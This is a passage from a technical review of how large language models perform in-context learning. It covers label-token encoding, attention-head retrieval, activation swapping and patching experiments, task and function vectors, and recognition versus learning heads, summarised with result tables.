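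In their prompts, the token before the label is usually a colon. In the film-review prompt it is the arrow, and below I use "arrow" for both. They tested Llama 3 and Falcon models on six classification datasets, mostly with four demonstrations. The layer numbers come from Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

To measure the encoding step, they compared the hidden states with sentence vectors from BGE M3, a separate model built to represent the meaning of texts. They checked whether texts that are close neighbours in one space are also neighbours in the other. Agreement at the arrows rose over layers 0 to 28 and then stayed high, while agreement at the label tokens was much lower. The model therefore seems to gather the meaning of the review at the arrow before it does so at the label token, a step that an account focused on label words leaves out.

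Demonstrations improved this encoding. Without them, the model encoded texts less well if it found their wording hard to predict. With eight demonstrations, that disadvantage disappeared. By contrast, Yang and colleagues saw little change in class separability between 4 and 24 demonstrations. But class separability measures only how distinct the classes are, and a text's encoding can become richer without making the text easier to classify.

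The merging step follows once the encoding has stopped improving. Attention heads copy the arrow's state to the label token next to it, whether or not the label is correct. They do the same for neighbouring tokens elsewhere in the text, so this appears to be a general behaviour learned in training rather than a special response to demonstrations.

Cho and colleagues tested what the label token then contains with a simple classifier that assigns each hidden state to the class with the nearest average. A classifier trained on the hidden states of arrows could also recognise the review's class at the label token, even when the label was wrong. A second classifier, trained on label tokens, responded to the label word instead. A "negative" wrongly attached to a favourable review therefore stores two separate pieces of information, that the review was favourable and that its label was "negative".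 The information about the review became harder to read after about layer 35.

The two pieces interfere slightly. A correct label made the review's class easier to read at the label token, and a wrong one made it harder. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is why a few wrong labels do little harm, and that large models are more sensitive to them because their bigger hidden states have more room to keep the pieces separate. They didn't directly test the explanation for large models.

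### Retrieval as a similarity search

In the retrieval step, attention heads at the answer position compare the query with the label tokens. Yu and Ananiadou, in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, treat the dot products that set a head's attention weights as a learned measure of how similar they are.

Suppose a head gives the three label tokens of the film-review prompt similarity scores of 0, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into attention weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the head raises each label's score in proportion to these weights, "positive" gains 0.79 and "negative" gains 0.21. Both labels' scores rise, and "positive" moves ahead in the same step. A head that can't distinguish the reviews gives each token a third of its attention, so "negative", which occurs twice, gains twice as much as "positive".

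Cho and colleagues found both types of head in later layers than those where the merging happens. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens did not favour the correct ones. The researchers think these heads help explain why models lean towards labels that occur often in the prompt. The heads that did favour the correct labels overlapped across datasets, but not completely, so a model may use partly different similarity measures for different tasks.

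Models are also more likely to give a demonstration's label when the demonstration is worded like the query, as Zhao and colleagues showed using labels unrelated to the task. For the query "The soundtrack enriches the entire movie", one demonstration was a paraphrase and another was the query with "enriches" changed to "diminishes". The models gave the paraphrase's label most often, but they gave the near-copy's label far more often than an unrelated sentence's label. Retrieval by similarity can therefore return the wrong label when two texts share most of their words.

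### What happens without each step

Cho and colleagues tested each step by cutting the attention connections it needs. They used Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.55% with four demonstrations. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they cut the connections at every layer.

| Connection cut | Change | Change after random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its arrow | −30.60 | −1.61 |
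| Query text to its arrow | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Demonstration's arrow to its label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Demonstrations' labels to the query's arrow | −10.22 | −0.06 |

For comparison, removing the demonstrations altogether cost 17.90 points, and random guessing would score 36.05 points below the intact model.

Cho and colleagues conclude that their circuit dominates. The figures support that for encoding, but much less for merging, since removing it lowers accuracy by only about 3 points. Label tokens could still get information from the review directly rather than through the arrow. The labels were also ordinary words, so the model could often choose correctly from training alone. Sun and colleagues removed both alternatives by blocking all of the input and using arbitrary labels, and accuracy fell close to guessing. The information that label tokens store about their reviews seems to matter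 most when the label words are arbitrary.

Cutting the demonstration texts did more damage than removing the demonstrations. The cut leaves a prompt full of labels with nothing meaningful attached, which may mislead the model as well as deprive it of information, so the full 30-point loss doesn't measure how much the encoding normally contributes. About half of the loss also came from cuts in the upper half of the layers, although the encoding should be complete well before then.

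When Cho and colleagues cut the demonstrations' labels off from the query, Llama 3 8B still scored about 58%. They took the highest-scoring label as the answer, so the model could not lose points by favouring other words. When Yang and colleagues disabled induction heads in the same model and scored it over the whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to zero. The interventions and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that attention to the demonstrations' labels matters more for getting the model to produce a label at all than for choosing between labels.

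Some information also reaches the answer by other routes. The encoding of the query can influence the output directly, as it must when there are no demonstrations. Several copies of the three-step circuit can run at once in different layers, which may blur the order of the steps in models with fewer layers. The model also predicts a label at every arrow in the prompt, so the final arrow can copy from earlier arrows instead of from the labels. Blocking this last route reduced performance by only 1.56 points.

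Cho and colleagues removed all layers of Llama 3 70B after layer 34 of 80. The remaining model scored 49.29% with its usual output step, but 84.27% with a nearest-average classifier trained on 256 labelled examples. The complete model scored 66.19% with its usual output step. By layer 34, the answer position therefore held better information about the class than even the complete model's answers showed.

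### One summary or many parts

"Stores the task" could mean that one hidden state summarises the whole rule, or that each label token holds part of it. When the task is to name capitals, a single pair is enough to suggest the rule, so every label token could hold all of it. But if "foo", "bar" and "baz" stand for hostile, favourable and neutral reviews, a hostile review labelled "foo" doesn't show which label goes with favourable ones. The model needs several pairs, and the rule may exist only as a collection of them.

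Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used patching in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They report that in categorisation tasks, where a model can infer the rule only from several demonstrations, each demonstration's information first moves to the position of its own answer, where it forms what they call a local task vector. They also report that no single task vector exists for these tasks.

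The 2024 version of *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* compares the two kinds of patch layer by layer. In the categorisation task, with eight demonstrations, patching the local vectors together worked, but patching a single task vector failed. The same happened in several other tasks that need more than one demonstration, even when the researchers averaged the single vector over the whole dataset. In a task that drew on factual knowledge, both patches helped, but the local vectors had their largest effect in earlier layers. The researchers infer that the local vectors in that task later converge into one summary.

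Patching many positions also transfers more information than patching one, which could explain some of the advantage. A failed patch at one position doesn't rule out a summary elsewhere in the model. Even so, the retrieval step would need a rule spread over the label tokens. A model that looks up the label of a similar review can follow the foo/bar/baz rule without combining its parts.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers the related conjecture that a task vector represents a single demonstration distilled from those in the prompt. If that is right, a task vector should work for naming capitals, where one good example conveys the rule, but fail for categories that no single example can define.

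## Blocking, masking and swapping computation by layer

If "positive" and "negative" both reach the top ten at layer 20 of 32 and "positive" pulls ahead only at layer 28, the model may still have classified the review as favourable much earlier. To find out, an experimenter has to change the computation at a given layer and check whether the answer changes.

Researchers have used four kinds of intervention:

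- Blocking sets selected attention weights to zero in a few layers.
- Masking removes attention to part of the prompt from one layer to the end of the model.
- Swapping replaces a hidden state with one from a prompt that has a different query and different labels.
- Transplanting inserts a hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without any.

Blocking and masking test whether the model needs certain information at a given depth, while swapping and transplanting test whether a hidden state holds enough information to change the answer. If blocking or masking has no effect, that doesn't prove the information was irrelevant, because later layers may have recovered it in another way.

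### Cutting label words off from the text before them

Wang and colleagues tested their anchor hypothesis by zeroing the attention from each label token to all earlier tokens in five layers. In the film-review prompt, this kept the first "negative" from drawing on the words about the dragging film in those layers. They used GPT2-XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), with one demonstration per class, on four datasets covering film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions.

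They measured how far the cut changed the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Label loyalty is the share of queries that get the same label with and without the cut. Word loyalty compares the five most probable words in the two runs. If $T$ and $T'$ are the two sets of words, it is

$$J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|},$$

so a run that keeps four of the five words scores 4/6, or 0.67.

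Isolating the label words in the first five layers lowered both measures considerably. Isolating them in the last five layers had almost no effect, and neither did isolating random non-label words. The two measures can also give different results. For one news story, the model chose "World" from the label set with and without the isolation, but its top five words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The label words had dropped in the ranking of the whole vocabulary, but "World" was still ahead of the other labels. In this example, the information that the label tokens gathered in early layers mattered more for raising the labels in the ranking than for choosing among them.

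Blocking the last five layers of GPT2-XL would do little harm under almost any account, because anything a label token picks up in layer 46 can influence the answer only through the two remaining layers. Comparing the first and last five layers therefore doesn't show that label tokens have finished gathering information by layer 5. When Sun and colleagues blocked the path from reviews to their labels in Mistral-7B, accuracy kept falling until the block reached layer 17 of 32.

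Wang and colleagues' evidence for the deep half of the hypothesis is a correlation, because they did not block attention from the answer position to the label tokens. They added up the attention from the answer position to each class's label tokens in a layer and used the totals to predict which label the model would output. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The score approached 0.8 in the deep layers, which by their count include the whole second half of GPT2-XL (layers 25 to 48). The correlation would also appear if earlier layers had already chosen the label and attention then followed that choice.

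In another experiment, they did change this attention. They trained a multiplier for the attention to each class's label tokens, separately for every head and layer, on four extra labelled examples per class. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.90% to 68.64%, whereas adding the same examples to the prompt as demonstrations lowered it to 46.87%. Changing the attention to label tokens can evidently change which label the model ranks first. But the multipliers acted in all layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show which layers determine the label. The multipliers were also the same for every query, so part of the gain may have come from correcting a general preference for one label.

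GPT2-XL and GPT-J were close to guessing when the labels were unrelated to the task, so Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-33B to test SST-2 with "A" and "B" in place of the sentiment labels. The model reached 83.0% accuracy with eight demonstrations per class. Isolating the labels again did more damage in the first five layers than in the last five, and attention to them in deeper layers again predicted the output. Because "A" and "B" are unrelated to sentiment, these results fit the view that label tokens take in information from their reviews.

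They also tested how much of the demonstrations the model needed by discarding everything except the saved hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent.

| What the model kept | GPT2-XL: label loyalty | Word loyalty | Accuracy | GPT-J: label loyalty | Word loyalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
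| Full demonstrations | 100 | 100 | 51.90 | 100 | 100 | 56.82 |
| States of label and formatting words | 79.47 | 62.17 | 45.04 | 89.06 | 75.04 | 55.59 |
| Label and formatting words as plain text | 51.05 | 36.65 | 38.77 | 53.45 | 43.85 | 40.83 |
| States of formatting words and random other words | 48.96 | 5.59 | 39.96 | 49.03 | 2.16 | 31.51 |
| The best of 20 such random sets | 57.52 | 4.49 | 41.72 | 71.10 | 11.36 | 52.34 |

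The saved states preserved the answers much better than the plain words did, so they must contain information from the rest of the demonstrations. In the last row, with the best random set, GPT-J still gave the same label for 71% of queries and lost only 4.5 points of accuracy, but its top five words changed almost completely. It could still rank the labels fairly well against each other without the label words, but it no longer put the same words at the top of the vocabulary. The top words also depended on the formatting. When the researchers kept only the label states, the model favoured common words such as "the".

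### Removing the demonstrations from a given layer onward

In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh looked for the depth at which a model no longer needs to attend to its demonstrations. They removed all attention to the demonstrations from layer $l$ onwards and repeated the test for every $l$. If the model still performs the task with a mask that starts at layer 15, the positions that remain visible must hold enough information about the task by that layer.

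The tasks were translating between English and French and writing short Python programs. Translation prompts contained five examples, separated by "Q:" and "A:" so that the format did not name the task. The table shows roughly the layer beyond which starting the mask later brought little or no further improvement in translation quality.

| Model | Layers | Translation levelled off at |
|---|---|---|
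| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | Layer 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Layers 15 to 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to French | 32 | Layer 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French to English | 32 | Layer 13 |

The instruction-tuned Llama levelled off at about the same layers as the base version. On the programming task, the code model StarCoder2 levelled off at layer 19 with 3 billion parameters and at layers 20 to 23 with 7 billion. Llama 2, which wrote code poorly, improved only gradually as the mask moved up, without a clear turning point.

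Where there was a turning point, performance changed abruptly. It was close to zero when the mask started in the early layers, but moving the start up through a few middle layers recovered more than 80% of the model's best performance. Llama 3.1 depended on the query until later layers than on the demonstrations. When the researchers masked the query instead, performance often levelled off only a few layers before the end. The model thus seems to identify the task from the demonstrations by about the middle layers and to continue processing the particular sentence after that.

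The early layers could store the task at any of the positions that stayed visible, including the words of the query, so the turning point is little evidence of where in the prompt the task is stored. It also doesn't mean that the later attention heads are unused. In translation, Sia and colleagues could completely switch off only about 10% of the heads.

These results don't apply directly to choosing a label. Once a model has identified the task as translation into French, it can produce the French word from what it learned in training. But if the task is to answer "cat" for a true statement, the model must get that word from the demonstrations, and it may need to attend to them again in late layers, after it has determined whether the statement is true.

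### Swapping hidden states between prompts with different labels

In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested whether a model solves the task before it finds the required word. They call the two steps the inference function and the verbalization function. In their main example, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

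In the source prompt, the demonstrations use "true" and "false", and the model answers "true". In the target prompt, "cat" takes the place of "true" and "dog" the place of "false". The target also has a different query, to which the model answers "dog". The experimenters take the hidden state at the answer position of the source prompt after some layer and put it in the same place in the target run. The remaining layers then process the source's hidden state while they can still attend to the target's demonstrations. The output shows what happened:

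| Output after the swap | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "dog" | The inserted state did not yet settle the answer, and later layers worked it out from the target's own query |
| "cat" | The inserted state settled the answer, and later layers expressed it with the target's labels |
| "true" | The inserted state already determined the source's label word |

"Cat" is the informative outcome because neither prompt produces it without the swap. The flip rate is the share of cases in which "cat" appears. Tao and colleagues regard a flip rate of 70% as adequate evidence for their account and 90% as very strong evidence.

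In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output at "dog". At layers 18 to 20, nearly all the label sets reached flip rates of at least 70%. From layer 21 onwards, the output gradually shifted to "true". When both prompts used "true" and "false", swaps worked from layer 18 through layer 27, the last one tested. Swaps therefore transferred the class from layer 18 onwards, but the remaining layers could translate it into new labels only if the swap happened by about layer 20.

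Tao and colleagues found the same sequence in three other models and on sentiment and news-topic tasks. They mostly used 16 demonstrations for two-label tasks and 32 for the four news topics. The table lists the layers where the swap produced the right answer in the target's labels.

| Model (layers) | MultiNLI, inference: cat/dog | RTE, inference: cat/dog | IMDb, film reviews: cat/dog | AG News, topics: 1/2/3/4 |
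|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (28) | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–19 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 15–19 | 17–19 | 17 | 17–18 |
| Gemma-2-27B (46) | 24–29 | 24–31 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (80) | 34–52 | 34–39 | 39–52 | 35–47 |

In every model, the starting layer changed little with the task and was between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the way through. The last layer of the range varied much more, so the depth at which a model's choice of label word becomes final seems to depend on the words and the task. In some cases the range was a single layer, which is hardly enough for a separate stage.

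A preliminary study on RTE trained a linear classifier to read the answer from Gemma-7B's hidden states in prompts that used "true" and "false" as labels. When applied to prompts with other labels, the classifier remained accurate at layers 15 to 20 but fell to chance in the last 8 layers. The middle layers thus appear to represent the answer in much the same way whatever the labels are, while the last layers appear to represent it differently for each label set.

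### Did the swap carry an answer or only a query?

A swap could also succeed if the inserted state contained only the meaning of the source's query and the later layers solved the task again with the target's demonstrations. They would still output "cat", even though the early layers had not inferred anything.

To test this, Tao and colleagues changed the task instead of the labels. Each MultiNLI sentence pair can also be labeled for a different question, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation, or whether the pair comes from government files or fiction. The task in the source prompt was to answer one of these questions, while the task in the target prompt was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. Both tasks used the labels "true" and "false". The output would match the answer to the target's question if later layers solved the task again, or the answer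 to the source's question if the inserted state already held an answer.

The output began to follow the source's question at or near the layer where the label experiment had started to work. This began at layer 18 in Gemma-7B for all four alternative questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, it began at layer 34 for the questions about negation and shared words, but only at layer 40 or 41 for those about where the text came from. This is good evidence that the state held more than the query.

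The experiment with alternative questions is weaker than the label experiment, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The flip rates varied more between questions, and in one setting with Mistral-7B they did not clearly exceed chance early enough to support the account. Gemma-7B was only about 60% accurate on three of the four alternative questions. The prompts also needed written instructions, because the models did not learn the alternative questions well enough from demonstrations alone.

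Because both prompts in this control used the same two label words, an early trace of the word "true" could have helped the transfer. A stricter test would change both the question and the labels. If the source prompt had a negation question with the labels "true" and "false", and the target prompt had an inference question with the labels "cat" and "dog", neither the source's label word nor solving the target's task again could explain a correct answer of "cat".

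The second step could be the retrieval that Cho and colleagues describe. After a swap, the answer position would attend to a demonstration with the same class as the inserted state and copy "cat" from it. Sun and colleagues found that the heads in Mistral-7B that pick out labels of the matching class are mostly in layers 18 and 19. In the film-review and news experiments above, the swap stopped working in that model at layers 17 and 18. This agreement gives the idea some support, although the two groups used different prompts.

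### Transplanting a task into a prompt without demonstrations

A swap between two few-shot prompts leaves demonstrations available to the later layers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted a single hidden state and then removed the demonstrations to test whether that state could replace them all.

For naming capitals, they would give the model pairs such as France and Paris, followed by a dummy query. They saved the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $L$. In a second run, the model saw only the real query and an arrow, and they overwrote the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the saved one. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $\theta(S)$ for the saved state, which they call a task vector, the hypothesis is that

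$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S)),$$

where $T$ is the ordinary run and $f$ is the run with the inserted vector.

The experiments covered seven models and 18 tasks, including letter sequences, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The procedure kept about 80 to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while prompts without the vector reached only 10 to 20%. Results varied by task. On naming capitals, the 40-layer LLaMA 13B scored 84% with the vector and 86% with demonstrations, but on giving the previous letter of the alphabet it scored only 34% with the vector and 50% with demonstrations. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in the LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers.

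In an ordinary few-shot run, later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tested whether they do by leaving demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector for another task. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time when the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, and it capitalised 77% of the time when the demonstrations showed the next letter and the vector was for capital letters. The vector mostly overrode the demonstrations, which agrees with Sia and colleagues' finding that models can translate without attending to the demonstrations after the middle layers.

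Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over many correct few-shot prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effects across tasks, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, mainly attended to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs,

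$$v_t = \sum_{(l,k) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{k}^{\,l}(t),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads and $\bar a_k^{\,l}(t)$ is the average output of head $k$ in layer $l$ on that task. Unlike a task vector, it is added to the hidden state at the answer position instead of replacing it.

Todd and colleagues evaluated the vectors only on queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. Without demonstrations, adding the vector at layer 9 of 28 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding it at layer 26 of 80 raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding it in late layers had little effect. Later layers must therefore turn the vector into an answer for the particular query, because a vector that simply raised the answer's score should also have worked close to the output.

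### Raising the possible answers is not enough

Decoding these vectors into words gives evidence on whether a model prepares a set of answers before it chooses one. When Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-J's task vector for capitals, the top tokens included "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Tokyo". Todd and colleagues decoded past-tense verbs from the function vector for the past tense, and plural nouns from the one for plurals. Neither kind of vector depended on a particular real query, so these words look more like a whole family of answers rising in rank together than a choice between answers.

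However, the pattern was far from universal. The top tokens decoded from Pythia 12B's function vector for capitals were mostly single letters and words like "the", and GPT-J's vector for translation into French decoded to fragments. Both vectors could still make the models perform the tasks.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether raising the probability of the right words explains the effect. For each task, they built one vector that reproduced the function vector's probabilities for its top 100 words, and another that reproduced them for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy without demonstrations.

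| Task | Function vector | Matched on 100 words | Matched on all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising words | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals of countries | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching a function vector's top 100 words was nearly useless for four of the six tasks. It worked best for capitals, where the words themselves may have given later layers information about the task. A function vector therefore contains information that its top-ranked words don't capture. A model could likewise rank the labels "positive" and "negative" highest and still lack the information it needs to apply the task.

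### The task vector appears just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, 2025) tested whether a model gradually builds up a single vector that can stand in for the demonstrations and keeps it available throughout the prompt. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and prompts that alternated between "Q:" and "A:". They extracted hidden states from each of these formatting tokens and inserted them at the corresponding token of a prompt without demonstrations.

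States from the colon just before the answer worked well, and worked better with more demonstrations. States from the other formatting tokens restored almost no accuracy on most tasks. A linear classifier could still use the states from any of these tokens to identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. Differences in vocabulary made some tasks easier to tell apart, but the classifier also did well on a subset of tasks with a shared vocabulary.

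The hidden state at a position can thus contain information that identifies the task without making the model perform it. This weakens arguments that rest only on decoding a task from early hidden states. In Zhao and colleagues' test, for example, the task name "capital" ranks highly at the label token "Berlin", but that information might not make the model perform the task.

The experiment doesn't contradict the anchor hypothesis, because Li and colleagues did not run the corresponding test on the demonstrations' answer words. Label tokens could still store details of their own examples, and the colon before the answer could combine those details into a task vector. The distinction between positions is also not absolute, since states from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when the researchers inserted them at the colon before the answer, where the model normally uses such information.

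In two tasks that required counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words, the transplanted vector recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy, even with 32 demonstrations. The models improved considerably with more examples, so they had learned something that the single vector did not transfer. When a prompt required several different operations in a row, the vector usually supported only the first. The representations for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers.

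These limits agree with Zheng and colleagues' finding that categorisation rules can be hard to compress into one vector. They may also reflect the method, because Li and colleagues intervened on one token and one layer at a time, so a task spread over several positions or layers would appear absent.

### Class first or label set first

The swapping experiments suggest that the answer position represents the class ("this statement is true") before it favours either "cat" or "dog", and that later layers convert the class into the label "cat". In the two-stage claim, the label set comes first, so "cat" and "dog" rise together at the answer position and later layers select one of them.

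A successful swap shows that the model does not need its labels to rise early. When Tao and colleagues replaced Gemma-7B's hidden state at layer 18, they removed everything the first 18 layers had added at the answer position, including any rise of "cat" and "dog". The replacement came from a prompt that used neither word as a label. The model still answered "cat", so the last ten layers must have brought that word to the top without earlier preparation at that position.

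The experiments show that the model stops changing the class before it stops changing the label words, but they don't show when either first appears. Both could be present in some form much earlier. A swap at layer 10 might carry the class, and later layers might then overwrite it after attending to the target's own query. Similarly, a state from layer 18 might already favour "true" and "false", and later layers might replace them after attending to the target's labels.

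Gupta and colleagues patched states from sentiment prompts into multiple-choice questions. Their results fit either order, because the inserted state could have held the class as well as the label set. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments on Olmo, the right option's position transferred before its symbol, which suggests that the choice comes first. Symbol labels also appear late in Llama2-70B, well after ordinary words for the same judgement, which supports the same order.

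The news-topic swaps support the same conclusion. Swaps at some middle layers made the model output a related word, such as "science", "technology" or "politics", instead of the source's or target's label. "Science" and "technology" may be traces of the source's label "sci/tech", but "politics" was not a label in either prompt and tended to appear for stories labelled "world". The model seems to have retained the topic but not which word to use for it.

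Task vectors support a more general early stage, in which the model identifies the task. A vector from a dummy query gives the model the task and often raises the possible answers as a group. The model then works out the particular answer in later layers. This resembles the label-set-first order, but most of these tasks have open-ended answers that the model knows from training. In classification with arbitrary labels, the model could identify the task first, then the query's class, and finally the label word. The depths are compatible with that sequence, since function vectors worked about a third of the way through the model and the class swaps began to work between two-fifths and two-thirds of the way through. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks.

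Masking could test one part of this sequence. If Gemma-7B represents the class by layer 18 but still has to retrieve the word "cat" from the demonstrations, then masking attention to the demonstrations from layer 19 onwards should preserve the class information but make the model worse at predicting the label. The same mask should impair label prediction much less when the labels are "true" and "false".

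To find out whether the model identifies the class before the label set, a researcher would have to record the ranks of both labels, "cat" and "dog", in an ordinary run at layers 18 to 20, where the class already transfers. If both labels were still far down the vocabulary, the class would have come first. If both were near the top and neither was consistently ahead, the model would hold the class and the label set side by side and combine them later. The researcher could then lower both labels' scores by the same amount at that layer, without changing the difference between them. If the model still answered "cat" as often as before, the early rise of the label set would have been a by-product of the computation and not a step towards the answer.

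## Attention heads that raise the label set and heads that pick a label

The dot product of an attention head's output with a label's unembedding vector gives the head's direct effect on that label's score. Swapping a whole hidden state, by contrast, doesn't show which parts of the model produced the scores. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues use these direct effects to search for recognition heads, which raise the scores of the label set as a whole, and learning heads, which separate the correct label from the other labels.

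The experiments covered six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. Most of the results below come from Llama3-8B.

### Two scores for each head

Let $a$ be a head's output at the answer position, $u_y$ the unembedding vector of label $y$, and $y^*$ the correct label. Let $P$ be the projection onto the span of the label vectors, which keeps only the part of $a$ that some combination of those vectors can produce. The recognition score $R$ and the learning score $T$ are

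$$R(a) = \|Pa\|, \qquad T(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\|Pa\|}.$$

For each dataset, Yang and colleagues summed each head's scores over 50 prompts and selected the top 3% of heads on each measure, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B.

To see what the scores measure, suppose the label vectors are $A = (1, 1, 0)$ and $B = (1, -1, 0)$, and $A$ is correct. Their span contains every vector whose third entry is zero.

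| Head's output | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 3, 0) | +3 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| (−2, 0, 0) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The first head raises both labels equally and the second only separates them, but both outputs lie entirely in the span. The recognition score ranks the first head higher only because its output is longer. The third head has the highest recognition score, although it doesn't raise the labels' average score. The fourth lowers both labels, and its recognition score is as high as the first head's. A high recognition score therefore means a head strongly affects the labels, whether it raises, lowers or separates them.

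The learning score distinguishes the first two heads, but it divides by the length of the projected output, so it measures only its direction. A head that writes (0, 0.01, 0) also gets the maximum of 2, though it barely changes any label's score.

The head in the last row writes outside the span. A later head could read that third entry and use it to favour $A$, so a head like this can be essential to the choice without standing out on either measure.

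Yang and colleagues support the recognition score with a theorem. If a large share of a head's output lies in the label span, the output probably projects more strongly onto that span than onto a random span of the same size. But the theorem depends on the share $\|Pa\| / \|a\|$, while the ranking uses the length $\|Pa\|$, so an output of (2, 0, 10) outranks (1, 0, 0) even though most of the first vector lies outside the label span.

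They compared their method with a simpler one that Lieberum and colleagues used in 2023, which finds recognition heads by adding up a head's effects on all the labels and learning heads by its effect on the correct label. In the small case, the sum correctly identifies the recognition head, giving 4 for the first head, which raises both labels, and 0 for the second, which separates them. But the effect on the correct label is 2 for the first head and only 1 for the second, so it ranks the wrong head higher as a learning head. In Llama3-8B, the learning heads that the simpler method selected overlapped heavily with the recognition heads, and removing them did not reduce the model to guessing among valid labels.

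The projection has an advantage for recognition heads too, because it depends less on the exact label words. Yang and colleagues used the labels "positive" and "negative" to find the heads, then tested the models without those heads on prompts labelled "favourable" and "unfavourable". In five of the six models, removing the heads found with the projection score had a larger effect than removing those found with the simpler method.

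### The separating heads come first

The top-scoring heads that choose a label come in earlier layers, on average, than those that raise the label set, though under the two-stage claim they should come later. The table gives the mean layer of the top 3% of heads of each kind, averaged over the datasets. It includes induction heads, which Yang and colleagues picked in the same way as in their work on hidden-state geometry.

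| Model (layers) | Learning heads | Induction heads | Recognition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (32) | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B (32) | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B (28) | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-7B (28) | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 |
| Yi-34B (60) | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 |

To check this order, Yang and colleagues scored the hidden states at every layer. The correct label moved ahead of the wrong ones after only a few layers, while the highest-scoring label overtook the highest-scoring non-label token much later.

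The second event is harder, though. A label has to outscore only a few tokens to lead the label set, but roughly a hundred thousand to rank first overall. Both labels could climb from rank 50,000 to rank 20 in the early layers and still score below the best non-label token. The curves therefore show that the labels reach the top late, but the labels may have started rising earlier.

The recognition score doesn't correct for vector length, so it may also favour later layers if heads there write longer vectors. Dividing each score by the length of the head's full output would test this. The objection applies less to the learning heads' position, which also agrees with the swapping experiments, where the hidden state determined the class before the label word.

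Recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' label tokens, while learning heads attend mostly to the query. A head that attends to "warm" in the query and promotes "positive" could get a high learning score without using any of the demonstrations' input-label pairs. The term "learning head" therefore describes what the head writes and doesn't prove task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense.

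### Removing heads and adding their outputs

Yang and colleagues measured the two effects separately by recording accuracy over the whole vocabulary and the share of answers that were valid labels. Removing the top recognition heads reduced the share of valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10 points. Uniform guessing among the labels would average 40.48% accuracy on these datasets.

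Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped far more than expected by chance. This supports the earlier inference that, without its induction heads, Llama2-70B mostly stopped producing valid labels.

Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left the labels intact but made the text-label pairs useless. Removing learning heads then had little effect, while removing recognition heads was still severely harmful. When they replaced the labels with digits instead, removing the original recognition heads had little effect, and removing the learning heads was as harmful as before.

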